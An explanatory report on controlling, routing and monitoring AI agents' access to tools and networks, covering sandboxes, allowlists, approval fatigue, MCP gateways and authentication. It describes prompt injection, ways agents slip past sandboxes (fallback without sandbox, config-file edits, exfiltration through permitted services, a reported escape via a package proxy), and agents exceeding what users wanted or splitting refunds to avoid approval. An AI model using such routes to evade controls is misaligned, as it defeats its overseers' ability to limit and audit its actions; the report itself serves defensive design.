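# Controlling, routing and monitoring AI agents' access to tools and networks

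## What an AI agent can reach, and where its access can be controlled

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps and carries them out by calling tools. It can read files, run commands, search the web, send messages or change database records on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that set the task. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, contrast agents with older automation such as trading bots, whose possible actions an observer could mostly list in advance. Nobody can draw up that list for an agent, so the people responsible for one need software and institutions that decide which actions it may take, send its traffic through points where someone can check it, and keep a record of what it does.

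Widely used AI agents already have broad reach but lack many protections. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five such agents, including the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, against thirteen capabilities. These include running commands, opening network connections and starting sub-agents (agents that do part of another agent's task). All five products document every capability on the list, at least in part. Li and colleagues also judged that agents lack 65 of 116 mechanisms found in operating-system textbooks, and most of the missing mechanisms are protections.

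### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how that text leads to action. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one expects. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The surrounding software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit. Because the model never runs anything itself, other software can always refuse or log a request before it is executed.

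Who controls a tool call depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run in the developer's own software. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer usually learns what ran only after it has finished. A company monitoring its own network would see a connection to Anthropic but none to the sites the search visited.

Updating a software library is one example. A library is a package of other people's code that a program relies on, and old versions often contain security holes. Teams can now assign the update to an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. According to *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), the agent studies how the program uses the library, writes the change, tries to repair any tests that the update breaks and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposal that someone reviews before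 it becomes part of the program.

For this job, the agent needs to reach the model's own service, since every turn of the loop sends a request to the servers that run the model. It also needs a package source to download the new version, the code host to read the program and submit the change, and a credential that the code host will accept. Cutting the agent off from the network would be safe but would make the job impossible. Running the tests also runs the new library, so the machine has to confine a stranger's code as well as the agent's commands.

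### Five places for a control

An agent's access can be controlled on the machine where it runs, at the exit from its network, in a tool gateway (a server between agents and tools that checks, forwards and records each tool call), at the website that receives the request, or in the data centre that runs the model. Each of these places has a different operator, who can see different things about the library update.

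| Control point | Who usually runs it | What the operator can see or stop | What the operator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | The principal, or a company that hosts the agent | Files, commands and programs that the agent starts | What other services do with a request after it leaves |
| The network exit | The same party, often with a proxy, a server that passes requests on | The destination of each connection | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy decrypts it |
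| The tool gateway | The principal or a supplier | The name and inputs of each tool call | Anything the agent does by another path |
| The receiving website | The package source or the code host | Requests that arrive, and the credential with each | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| The data centre | The model's developer or a cloud company | For the developer, the text going into and out of the model; for the building's operator, machines and traffic volumes | Actions on other machines between two requests to the model |

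GitHub combines several of these controls for its own agent, Copilot cloud agent. At the network exit, a firewall restricts the agent to an allowlist of permitted destinations, which by default lets it download libraries. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears in the pull request for the reviewer to see. At the code host, the agent can write to only one branch (a separate copy of the code) and cannot approve or merge its own work. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either. GitHub is unusually well placed to do this because it runs both the agent's environment and the code host. A company that runs one supplier's agent on its own laptops and uses another supplier's code host has to get the same result from suppliers that may never have coordinated with each other.

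### Gating, routing and monitoring

Controls at any of the five points do one or more of three jobs. The first is gating, which means deciding whether an action may happen. For example, the code host gates merges when it refuses any that lack a reviewer's approval. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* describes a very simple gate, in which the service that proposes library updates now waits until a release has been public for at least three days. Presumably the delay gives other people time to notice a bad release. The gate works without knowing what an agent intends.

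Routing determines the path that an action takes. For example, a company might block direct connections to the package source and make every download pass through its own proxy. Gating depends on routing because a gate has no effect on traffic that goes around it. Tool gateways depend on routing for the same reason, including those built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools.

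Monitoring shows what happened but doesn't stop anything by itself, although a fast enough alert lets someone step in. Assigning responsibility also depends more on monitoring when agents are involved because, as Tang and Saadé note, accountability no longer rests on a single click or command by a person.

### Anderson's three conditions

The usual test for a gate comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. Its analysis therefore applies well to an agent that a principal has deliberately let in.

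The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- It must check every request.
- It must resist tampering.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Anderson checked a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, against these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so some requests escaped the check. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse,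 and testers had already broken into it. Anderson had little faith in break-in tests as proof of safety, because if the testers fail, the security of the system is still unknown.

Li and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt, such as one telling the agent to stay inside one folder, meets none of the three conditions. The model may not follow the instruction, so it does not bind every request. The instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the web pages and files that the agent reads, and text from those can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect well enough to verify.

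Li and colleagues audit eleven kinds of defence. Four work through the model's input or training, and none of these fully meets any condition, although training a model to rank instructions above data partly meets the condition of checking every request. All seven defences outside the model pass on coverage and tampering, though Li and colleagues add that a check covers only the paths it sits on. Their marks for verifiability seem generous, because they ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson asked whether the mechanism itself is small enough to check. Li and colleagues give full marks to an ordinary sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach), yet most sandboxes rely on an operating-system kernel much larger than GCOS III.

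### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because agents receive instructions and data mixed together. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its principal. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. In the library update, the line could be in the release notes. Databases are vulnerable to a related attack, SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models inherently make no distinction between instructions and data. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.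 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's view that the problem may never be fully fixed.

It is still hard to say how common the attack is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the non-malicious injections were pranks. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools. Google's scan excluded social media, and the 32% rise doesn't measure how often agents obey the injections they read.

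### Writing the rule, and holding the action

If the model cannot control access itself, the system around it must. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats any program. The checks belong at what the paper calls the action boundary, the interfaces through which an agent touches files, runs commands, uses the network or saves information for later. Proxies and tool gateways can share this work, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

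Deciding what the rule should be is harder than enforcing it, and a system can perfectly enforce the wrong rule. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can state its permissions once, at installation. An agent receives a new task each time, in ordinary language, and often finds further instructions as it works. A rule like "may write to one branch" is easy to enforce, but what the principal means is "may change only what the update requires", and nobody has a reliable method for turning such a sentence into a formal rule.

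*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor outside the agent, addresses this difficulty. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must decide immediately, using only what has happened so far. Whether the action is legitimate often depends on where the underlying data came from and what the principal wanted. The monitor can determine the data's origin only approximately and cannot specify the principal's wishes in advance, so it will block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* adds the option of holding the action in a staging area and releasing it after a check. Part of its argument is that checking at the end takes fewer resources when violations are rare. The agent must also be told when an action is refused, or it will continue as if the action had taken effect.

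The draft pull request already works in much this way, since the change doesn't affect the main program until a person merges it. This approach suits downloads less well, because the agent needs the library's contents before it can continue.

### Credentials and signatures

Anderson's scheme assumes that the system can always identify who is making a request. On the internet, this usually depends on a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves to a service that the caller may use it. The service checks the credential but not the reason for the request, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction presents the same valid token and the request goes through. Security therefore depends on how much the credential permits and who holds it. GitHub's restriction to one branch limits the damage in the library update. Another precaution is to keep the key outside the agent's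 environment, in a relay that adds it to outgoing requests, so that the agent can use the access but cannot copy the key. Li and colleagues protected the key to the model's service this way in their laboratory set-up.

A cryptographic signature is a string of digits computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. GitHub's agent signs its changes, and the developer who assigned the task is named as co-author on each one, so the reviewer of the library update can be fairly confident about which agent made the change and at whose request. The signature does not show whether the new code is good, and GitHub tells users to check the code, since agents produce incomplete patches and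 miss unusual cases.

### Self-report and independent observation

A draft pull request typically includes the agent's account of what it changed and which tests passed. This is a self-report, meaning information sent by the party being tracked. The code host's record of which branch changed, and when, is an independent observation because it does not rely on the agent's cooperation. In shipping, a vessel's radio signal is likewise a self-report, while radar detection of its hull is an independent observation.

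An agent's transcript is easy to confuse with an audit trail. In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail, and the programs under audit can't reach it. Li and colleagues point out that the agent's own software writes the transcript, into files that the agent's tools can modify. A monitor like the one in *Kairos* sits on the host computer and handles every event going in or out, so it can keep a log that the agent did not write. That log can show that the agent contacted a package source at a certain time, but rarely why. An investigator still needs the transcript for the reasons, which is why Li and colleagues want an append-only log of every tool call, stored outside the agent, that links each action to the input that caused it.

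## Sandboxes with a list of permitted domains: GitLab's coding agents

A coding agent's sandbox often limits network access to an allowlist of domains, such as example.org. GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it like GitHub, confines its agents this way using Sandbox Runtime, software that Anthropic wrote for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company made Sandbox Runtime open source so that other teams could build safer agents.

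### One download, step by step

In the library update, the agent runs a command that starts a package manager, a program that fetches libraries. The package manager then tries to contact the package source. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the manual for Claude Code's sandbox, describes how such a request travels:

1. The operating system stops the package manager from opening a connection of its own. On macOS a built-in feature called Seatbelt does this, and on Linux the sandbox uses a program called bubblewrap.
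2. The package manager can still reach a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. It gives the proxy the name of the host that it wants.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist.
4. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If it is missing, the proxy refuses, or Claude Code first asks the user whether to add it.

Without the first step, a program could ignore the proxy. The block also covers every program that the command starts, including any script inside the new library. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the NVIDIA team that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, explains why the operating system has to enforce the block. The agent's own software can inspect a command before running it, but it can't see or stop what the resulting program does next.

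The limits on file and network access protect each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted file access could change system files to regain network access, while an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private key it can read. Anyone who loosens one limit therefore has to check that the other still works.

### What the proxy can see

Most internet traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the site that receives it, and the proxy in Sandbox Runtime doesn't decrypt any of it. The proxy can identify the host that the package manager connects to, but not which library it fetches or whether data is going in or out. If github.com is on the list, the proxy can't distinguish reading a public library from publishing the company's private code.

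Even the host's name comes from the program that makes the request. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the list.

To see more, the operator needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, reads it and sends it to the real destination over a second encrypted connection. Programs normally reject such a proxy because they don't trust its certificate, so the operator must install that certificate as trusted inside the sandbox. Claude Code lets customers plug in such a proxy, which can log every request and apply rules to the contents. One machine then handles every password and private file that passes through, so it needs strong protection.

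Anthropic uses a narrower version in the web edition of Claude Code, where a proxy handles only git, the program that carries code to and from a code host. The agent's git program logs in to the proxy with a credential that works nowhere else. The proxy checks that the change is going to the right repository (the project's store of code) and the right branch, then attaches the real credential and forwards the change to GitHub. GitHub places a similar restriction on its own agent, but enforces it as the code host. A company could build Anthropic's version without help from its code host.

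### GitLab's defaults

GitLab calls a job that an agent carries out a flow. A remote flow runs on a runner, a machine set aside for automated jobs, inside a container, which is a package of software kept apart from the rest of the machine. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* gives four destinations that a sandboxed flow can always reach and that nobody can remove:

- the flow's own environment, under the name localhost
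- the machine that runs the container
- the GitLab site that holds the project, such as gitlab.com and its subdomains
- GitLab's Duo Workflow Service, which the flow needs in order to work as an agent

The domains permitted by default include no public package source, so the sandbox blocks the download in the library update unless the project keeps its libraries on the GitLab site itself. GitHub's default allowlist, by contrast, lets the agent download libraries.

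A GitLab project can add the domains it needs one at a time, or switch on a list of more than a hundred recommended domains that covers most public package sources and many developer tools. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that the domains on it could be used to send data out. Anyone with an account can use some of them, such as Amazon's S3 storage service and GitHub's page for sharing code snippets. For the library update, adding a single package source is much safer than switching on the list.

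Administrators can decide whether a project may add to the list of permitted domains. In flexible mode, GitLab adds the project's permitted domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, GitLab ignores them. A project can block further domains in either mode.

### When the sandbox does not start

The sandbox applies only if the container includes Sandbox Runtime, the flow runs on a runner, and the job is allowed to create the separate user and file spaces that the sandbox is built from. GitLab's standard container includes Sandbox Runtime, but a project that supplies its own container has to install it.

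By default, a flow that cannot start the sandbox runs without it, which GitLab calls "graceful fallback". The agent can then reach anything that the runner can reach. The administrator's allowlist and blocklist still appear in the settings but have no effect, and anyone relying on them would have to read the warning in the job log to find out. Claude Code has the same default on a developer's own computer, but it also has a setting that prevents it from starting without the sandbox.

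This choice was presumably made because customers lose working time to refusals. On 3 June 2026, new projects with GitLab's default set-up could not start any flows while the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the outage to a configuration change that made the agent use a kind of connection the sandbox's proxy could not carry. Projects with their own set-up kept working.

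An earlier edition of GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, whose version history ends at GitLab 18.11, described only the fallback. GitLab has since added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When the setting is on, jobs fail if the sandbox is unavailable, and projects can't turn it off.

GitLab acknowledges that the job checks for a command with the sandbox's name, but that a project with its own container or set-up script controls what that command does. The setting therefore protects against accidents more than against someone who controls the project. It fails Anderson's second condition, that a gate must resist tampering.

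Another weakness is that the set-up script runs outside the sandbox. GitLab warns that it runs with the access tokens of whoever starts the flow, even if a colleague wrote the script. For jobs that have to stay confined, GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host or around its containers. This firewall keeps working when the sandbox does not start, and the project's files can't change it.

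Versions of Sandbox Runtime before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit when the list of permitted domains was empty, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. A user who chose the strictest possible policy could therefore end up with a very weak one. GitLab now requires version 0.0.20 or later, and its own list is never empty.

### How other companies' sandboxes differ

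Claude Code starts with no permitted domains and prompts the user about each new one. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, NemoClaw, which runs agents in a sandbox, similarly has an operator approve or deny each unlisted destination as the request comes in. GitLab's remote flows often run with no user present, so refusing outright makes more sense there.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can be stricter on Linux. A filter in the operating system's kernel blocks the calls that programs use to open network connections, so a confined program has no network access. This is simpler to check than a list of domains, but the library download has to happen outside the confined program.

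Docker, whose software runs containers, has the opposite default. Its sandbox for agents allows access to the public internet and blocks private networks and services on the local machine. This protects a company's internal systems from the agent but does little to stop data from leaking. GitLab's defaults protect better against leaks, but they always let the agent contact the machine that runs its container.

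Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Claude Code's sandbox confines only commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files follow separate permissions. Unless the user blocks access, commands in this sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. GitLab blocks the folder where credentials are usually stored and passes on only the settings that the flow needs.

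NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to destinations known to be good.
- Block writes to files outside the agent's workspace.
- Block all writes to configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user approves.

The third control exists because configuration files often contain commands that other programs run later, outside the sandbox. An agent that edits such a file can cause an action it could not carry out itself. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that researchers have found such weaknesses in several coding agents, and that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls them "trust handoff" flaws.

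Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings files. GitLab stores a project's network policy in a file in the repository, and its *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on branch protection and the review of proposed changes to protect that file. This works as long as the reviewer notices a new domain in the file and asks why it is there.

### Approval fatigue

Sandboxes became popular partly because asking a person about every action works badly. For a long time, Claude Code asked its user by default before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

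Most commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they do object when they're looking at something they want to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

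Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. That can't easily explain the fall during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. But the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

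Some of those remaining prompts ask whether to let a command reach a new domain, so a tired user may decide which domains the sandbox can reach. In Claude Code, approving a domain also allows it for later commands. NVIDIA's team rejects this approach and recommends requiring a new approval every time an action would break the sandbox's limits. That produces more prompts, which tires users again. To keep prompts rare, the team recommends a short allowlist for routine work. It also recommends a company-wide list of forbidden actions that no user can approve.

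Anthropic has gone further and handed most approvals to software. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action that simpler rules have not settled. This reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

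Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode. The test compared models and reviewers, not sandboxes. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review mode. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss something. A domain list applies the same limits whatever the model does, so it can limit the damage when the reviewer is wrong.

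### Scoring a sandbox

The word "sandbox" covers products with very different protections. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, tries to make them comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host computer, limits on resources (such as memory), files, the network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, explains the scale. The examples on the right apply the definitions and are not official scores.

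| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | A GitLab flow whose sandbox did not start |
| 1 | The limit works only if the confined program cooperates | A proxy setting that programs may ignore |
| 2 | Software outside the program's control enforces the limit, but an operator could change it | The domain proxy in GitLab's sandbox |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit and nobody can lift it once it applies | The filter that denies network calls in Codex |
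| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | The real git credential in the web edition of Claude Code |

The taxonomy also scores how finely a user can adjust each layer, from 0 to 3, and lists which operating systems a product needs. Fixed rules determine which threats a product counts as addressing. For example, it counts as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The project has scored 26 products and supplies a program that tests a running sandbox. However, according to TechRadar, nearly all the scores were inferred from documentation. A score taken from GitLab's documentation could describe either the first or the third row of the table, depending on whether the sandbox started in a given run.

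No product does well on all seven layers, so the taxonomy recommends combining several and taking the best score at each layer. This helps find gaps, but it assumes that a weak layer doesn't undermine a strong one. Anthropic's warning about files and the network suggests otherwise, because an agent that can alter certain files may be able to get around a well-built network limit.

Coder's chief executive identifies two further gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for responding when a sandbox fails, such as by shutting the agent down or replacing stolen credentials. It grades whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how quickly a person learns of a problem.

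He then tried to score the sandbox that OpenAI models broke out of in July 2026, but public reports left most of its layers unclear. He put its network layer at about 2, which is enough to pass that part of the data-theft rule. The scale measures how firmly a sandbox enforces its list, so a sandbox can pass that part even if its list includes a dangerous destination.

### What the permitted services can reach

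Each domain on an allowlist leads to a running service with its own connections and faults. Abeles (2026), in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, makes this the main objection to allowlists. People who write an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each domain. Abeles, who works in GitLab's threat research team, argues that they should also ask what the service can reach, because an agent that takes control of the service gains its connections too. In the July 2026 breach, the agents got out through a package proxy that their sandbox permitted.

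A package proxy is a server inside a company's network that fetches libraries from public sources and passes them on. Companies often install one so that their machines don't have to contact the internet directly. Using a proxy removes public sites from the agent's allowlist, which makes it harder to send data out. But the proxy itself needs internet access, so the company has replaced a list of public sites with one internal service that it must defend. According to Abeles, a private network alone would not have prevented the breach, because the permitted service was already inside it.

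His reply is to restrict the services too, in four ways:

- Block the functions that a downloading program never uses, such as the proxy's administrative controls.
- Let the proxy connect only to the package sources that it serves.
- Watch the proxy's traffic for anything unusual.
- Protect every internal service that an untrusted agent can reach as if it faced the open internet.

The second measure matters most for the library update, because if the proxy can reach only a few package sources, an agent that took it over would gain little access it didn't already have. Monitoring should also work fairly well. A proxy that serves ordinary build jobs has regular traffic, with short connections, small downloads and few failures, so a large outbound transfer would stand out. Agents may be harder to monitor than build jobs, since they choose their own steps and try new approaches when something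 fails. Abeles gives no test results for any of the four measures.

These measures require control over the service. A company can't limit what GitHub or a public package source connects to, or remove the administrative functions of somebody else's website. For public sites, it can permit narrower domains, decrypt and inspect the traffic, or leave the site off the list. A restricted package proxy also doesn't stop a harmful release from a genuine source, which is the risk that GitHub's three-day delay addresses.

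When the model runs in someone else's data centre, the list must include the model's own service. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way for data to leave through its own permitted service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led the company to revise its designs. Credentials kept outside the sandbox, as the git proxy keeps them, can't leak by this route or any other. The source code can't be kept outside, because the agent has to read it to update the library.

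## Gateways that check each tool call: the Model Context Protocol

A tool gateway receives the tool call itself, so it can distinguish a refund of 20 dollars from one of 20,000, unlike a sandbox's proxy, which usually can't read encrypted traffic. MCP makes gateways easier to build by giving every tool call the same format.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the latest revision dates from 28 July 2026, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced that revision. Automated systems probably make many of those downloads, so the figure isn't a count of users.

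### Finding and calling a tool

An application that runs an agent contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with MCP servers. Each server offers tools for tasks such as searching a customer database or issuing a refund. The application starts some servers on the user's machine. Others run on the internet, where anyone who knows the address can try to contact them.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, sets out the exchange:

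1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a formal definition of the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. The model reads the list and chooses a tool. The client then sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs, such as "get_weather" and "New York".
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client gives to the model.

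A server can also respond to a call with a question for the user, such as whether they really want to delete some data. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

Since the July revision, calls sent over the internet carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the body of the message. A gateway can therefore block calls to a particular tool without reading the body. To check an input, such as the size of a refund, it normally has to read the body. A server can also have clients copy chosen inputs into headers, but only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so the refund amount would have to be in cents.

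The specification recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. MCP's authorisation layer also doesn't define which tools and inputs a particular agent may use. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that the tool server or the software around the model has to enforce those rules.

### Who issues the token

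Authorisation in MCP controls which clients may use a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional. Servers on the user's machine take their credentials from the environment they run in. For servers on the internet, the specification builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password.

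An authorisation server issues the tokens. The organisation behind the MCP server may run it, or somebody else may. A client gets access as follows:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to find the authorisation server.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the MCP server that the client wants to reach and the permissions that it wants.
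3. The user approves, and the authorisation server sends the client a code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to prove that it is the program that started the process, so a stolen code is useless by itself.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

Each token is meant for one MCP server, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Otherwise, someone who stole a token from a calendar server could try it at a payment server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection works only if the authorisation server supports it.

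An MCP server often needs to call another service, as when a refund server calls a payment company. The refund server must use a separate token that the payment company accepts, rather than forward the client's token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If the client's token also worked at the payment company, the client could go there directly and avoid the refund server's limits. The payment company's records could show the wrong sender. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

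### Public servers without authentication

Many servers on the internet have no such protection. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

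Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data, so the 40.55% overstates how many servers put real data at risk. But one sampled server was a company's internal customer system whose operator had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

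OAuth is also easy to set up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. The tests required servers that let any client register itself automatically, so the sample was not random. Flaws in that registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The July revision of MCP discourages this kind of registration, and the protocol will eventually drop it.

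For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla tested 414 public servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the count by Zhou and colleagues. Some servers without OAuth may still have required a fixed key, and only 41% of those in Zhou and colleagues' count lacked all authentication. Padilla cites a count of more than 21,000 public MCP addresses in May 2026, so both studies probably missed many servers.

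A gateway also doesn't protect an open server. The company's own agents may go through the gateway, but everyone else can call the server directly.

### The path of one refund

Suppose that a shop has an agent answer customer complaints and gives it a tool for issuing refunds. A gateway between the agent and the refund tool would handle each call in six steps:

1. **Authenticate the agent.** The gateway checks the token that came with the call to establish which agent is calling and for whom.
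2. **Check the call.** It compares the tool and its inputs with a written policy, and refuses any tool that the policy doesn't name.
3. **Ask a person, if the policy says so.** It holds the call while a supervisor looks at the order, the amount and the recipient.
4. **Add the credential.** It attaches the key that the payment company accepts, which the model never holds.
5. **Forward the call.** It sends exactly the request that it checked, with nothing changed in between.
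6. **Record the call.** It stores the request, the decision and the result.

The shop's policy might contain three rules:

- The gateway forwards a refund of 100 dollars or less.
- It holds a larger refund until a supervisor approves it.
- It refuses any refund that would take the shop's total for the day above 1,000 dollars. The total includes approved refunds and covers all of the shop's agents.

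One morning could then go like this:

| Refund requested | Already refunded that day | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | Forwards it |
| $240 | $60 | Holds it until a supervisor approves |
| Seven refunds of $95 | $300 before the first | Forwards all seven |
| $95 | $965 | Refuses it, because the total would reach $1,060 |

Without the daily total, an agent that had followed an injected instruction could issue 95-dollar refunds all day, and no supervisor would see them. The total can't prevent the first few bad refunds, but it limits the loss.

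Companies can already buy software that enforces part of this policy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway with policies that control who may call which tool, through which gateway and under what conditions. In an example from its documentation, a user called "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500. Administrators can write such rules in English, and software converts them into formal policies. AWS warns that the wording must be unambiguous. For the shop, a refund of exactly $100 would be allowed under "up to $100" but not under "less than $100".

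The daily total is harder to enforce. Conditions in the standard policies can use AWS's record of who is calling and the current call's inputs, but not the amounts of earlier refunds. AWS also offers policies that depend on earlier calls. In its example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it looked up that account's balance within the past hour. This condition checks whether an earlier call happened, but the shop needs a running sum of refunds.

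A busy shop may run several copies of the gateway, and all of them have to share that total. Suppose the total is 965 dollars and two refunds of 30 dollars arrive at once. If each copy checks only its own refund, both will pass and the total will reach 1,025. The gateway therefore has to reserve the amount before it forwards the call, and release it if the payment fails. It also has to recognise a repeated call, since an agent that gets no answer may try again after the first refund has gone through.

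The agent could still avoid the policy's approval requirement by splitting the 240-dollar refund into three refunds of 80 dollars on the same order. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a limit for each order.

### Aegis and its test results

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built and tested a gateway that looks for dangerous content in tool calls. Part of Aegis sits inside the agent's own program, where it intercepts each tool call and pauses the agent. A separate service then checks the call in three stages:

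1. It extracts all the text from the inputs, including text buried up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known danger, such as attacks on databases and requests for files that hold passwords.
3. It applies the operator's own policies, such as one that lets the agent read a database but not change it.

Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to answer. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect a changed entry.

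Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tried. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the automatic checks.

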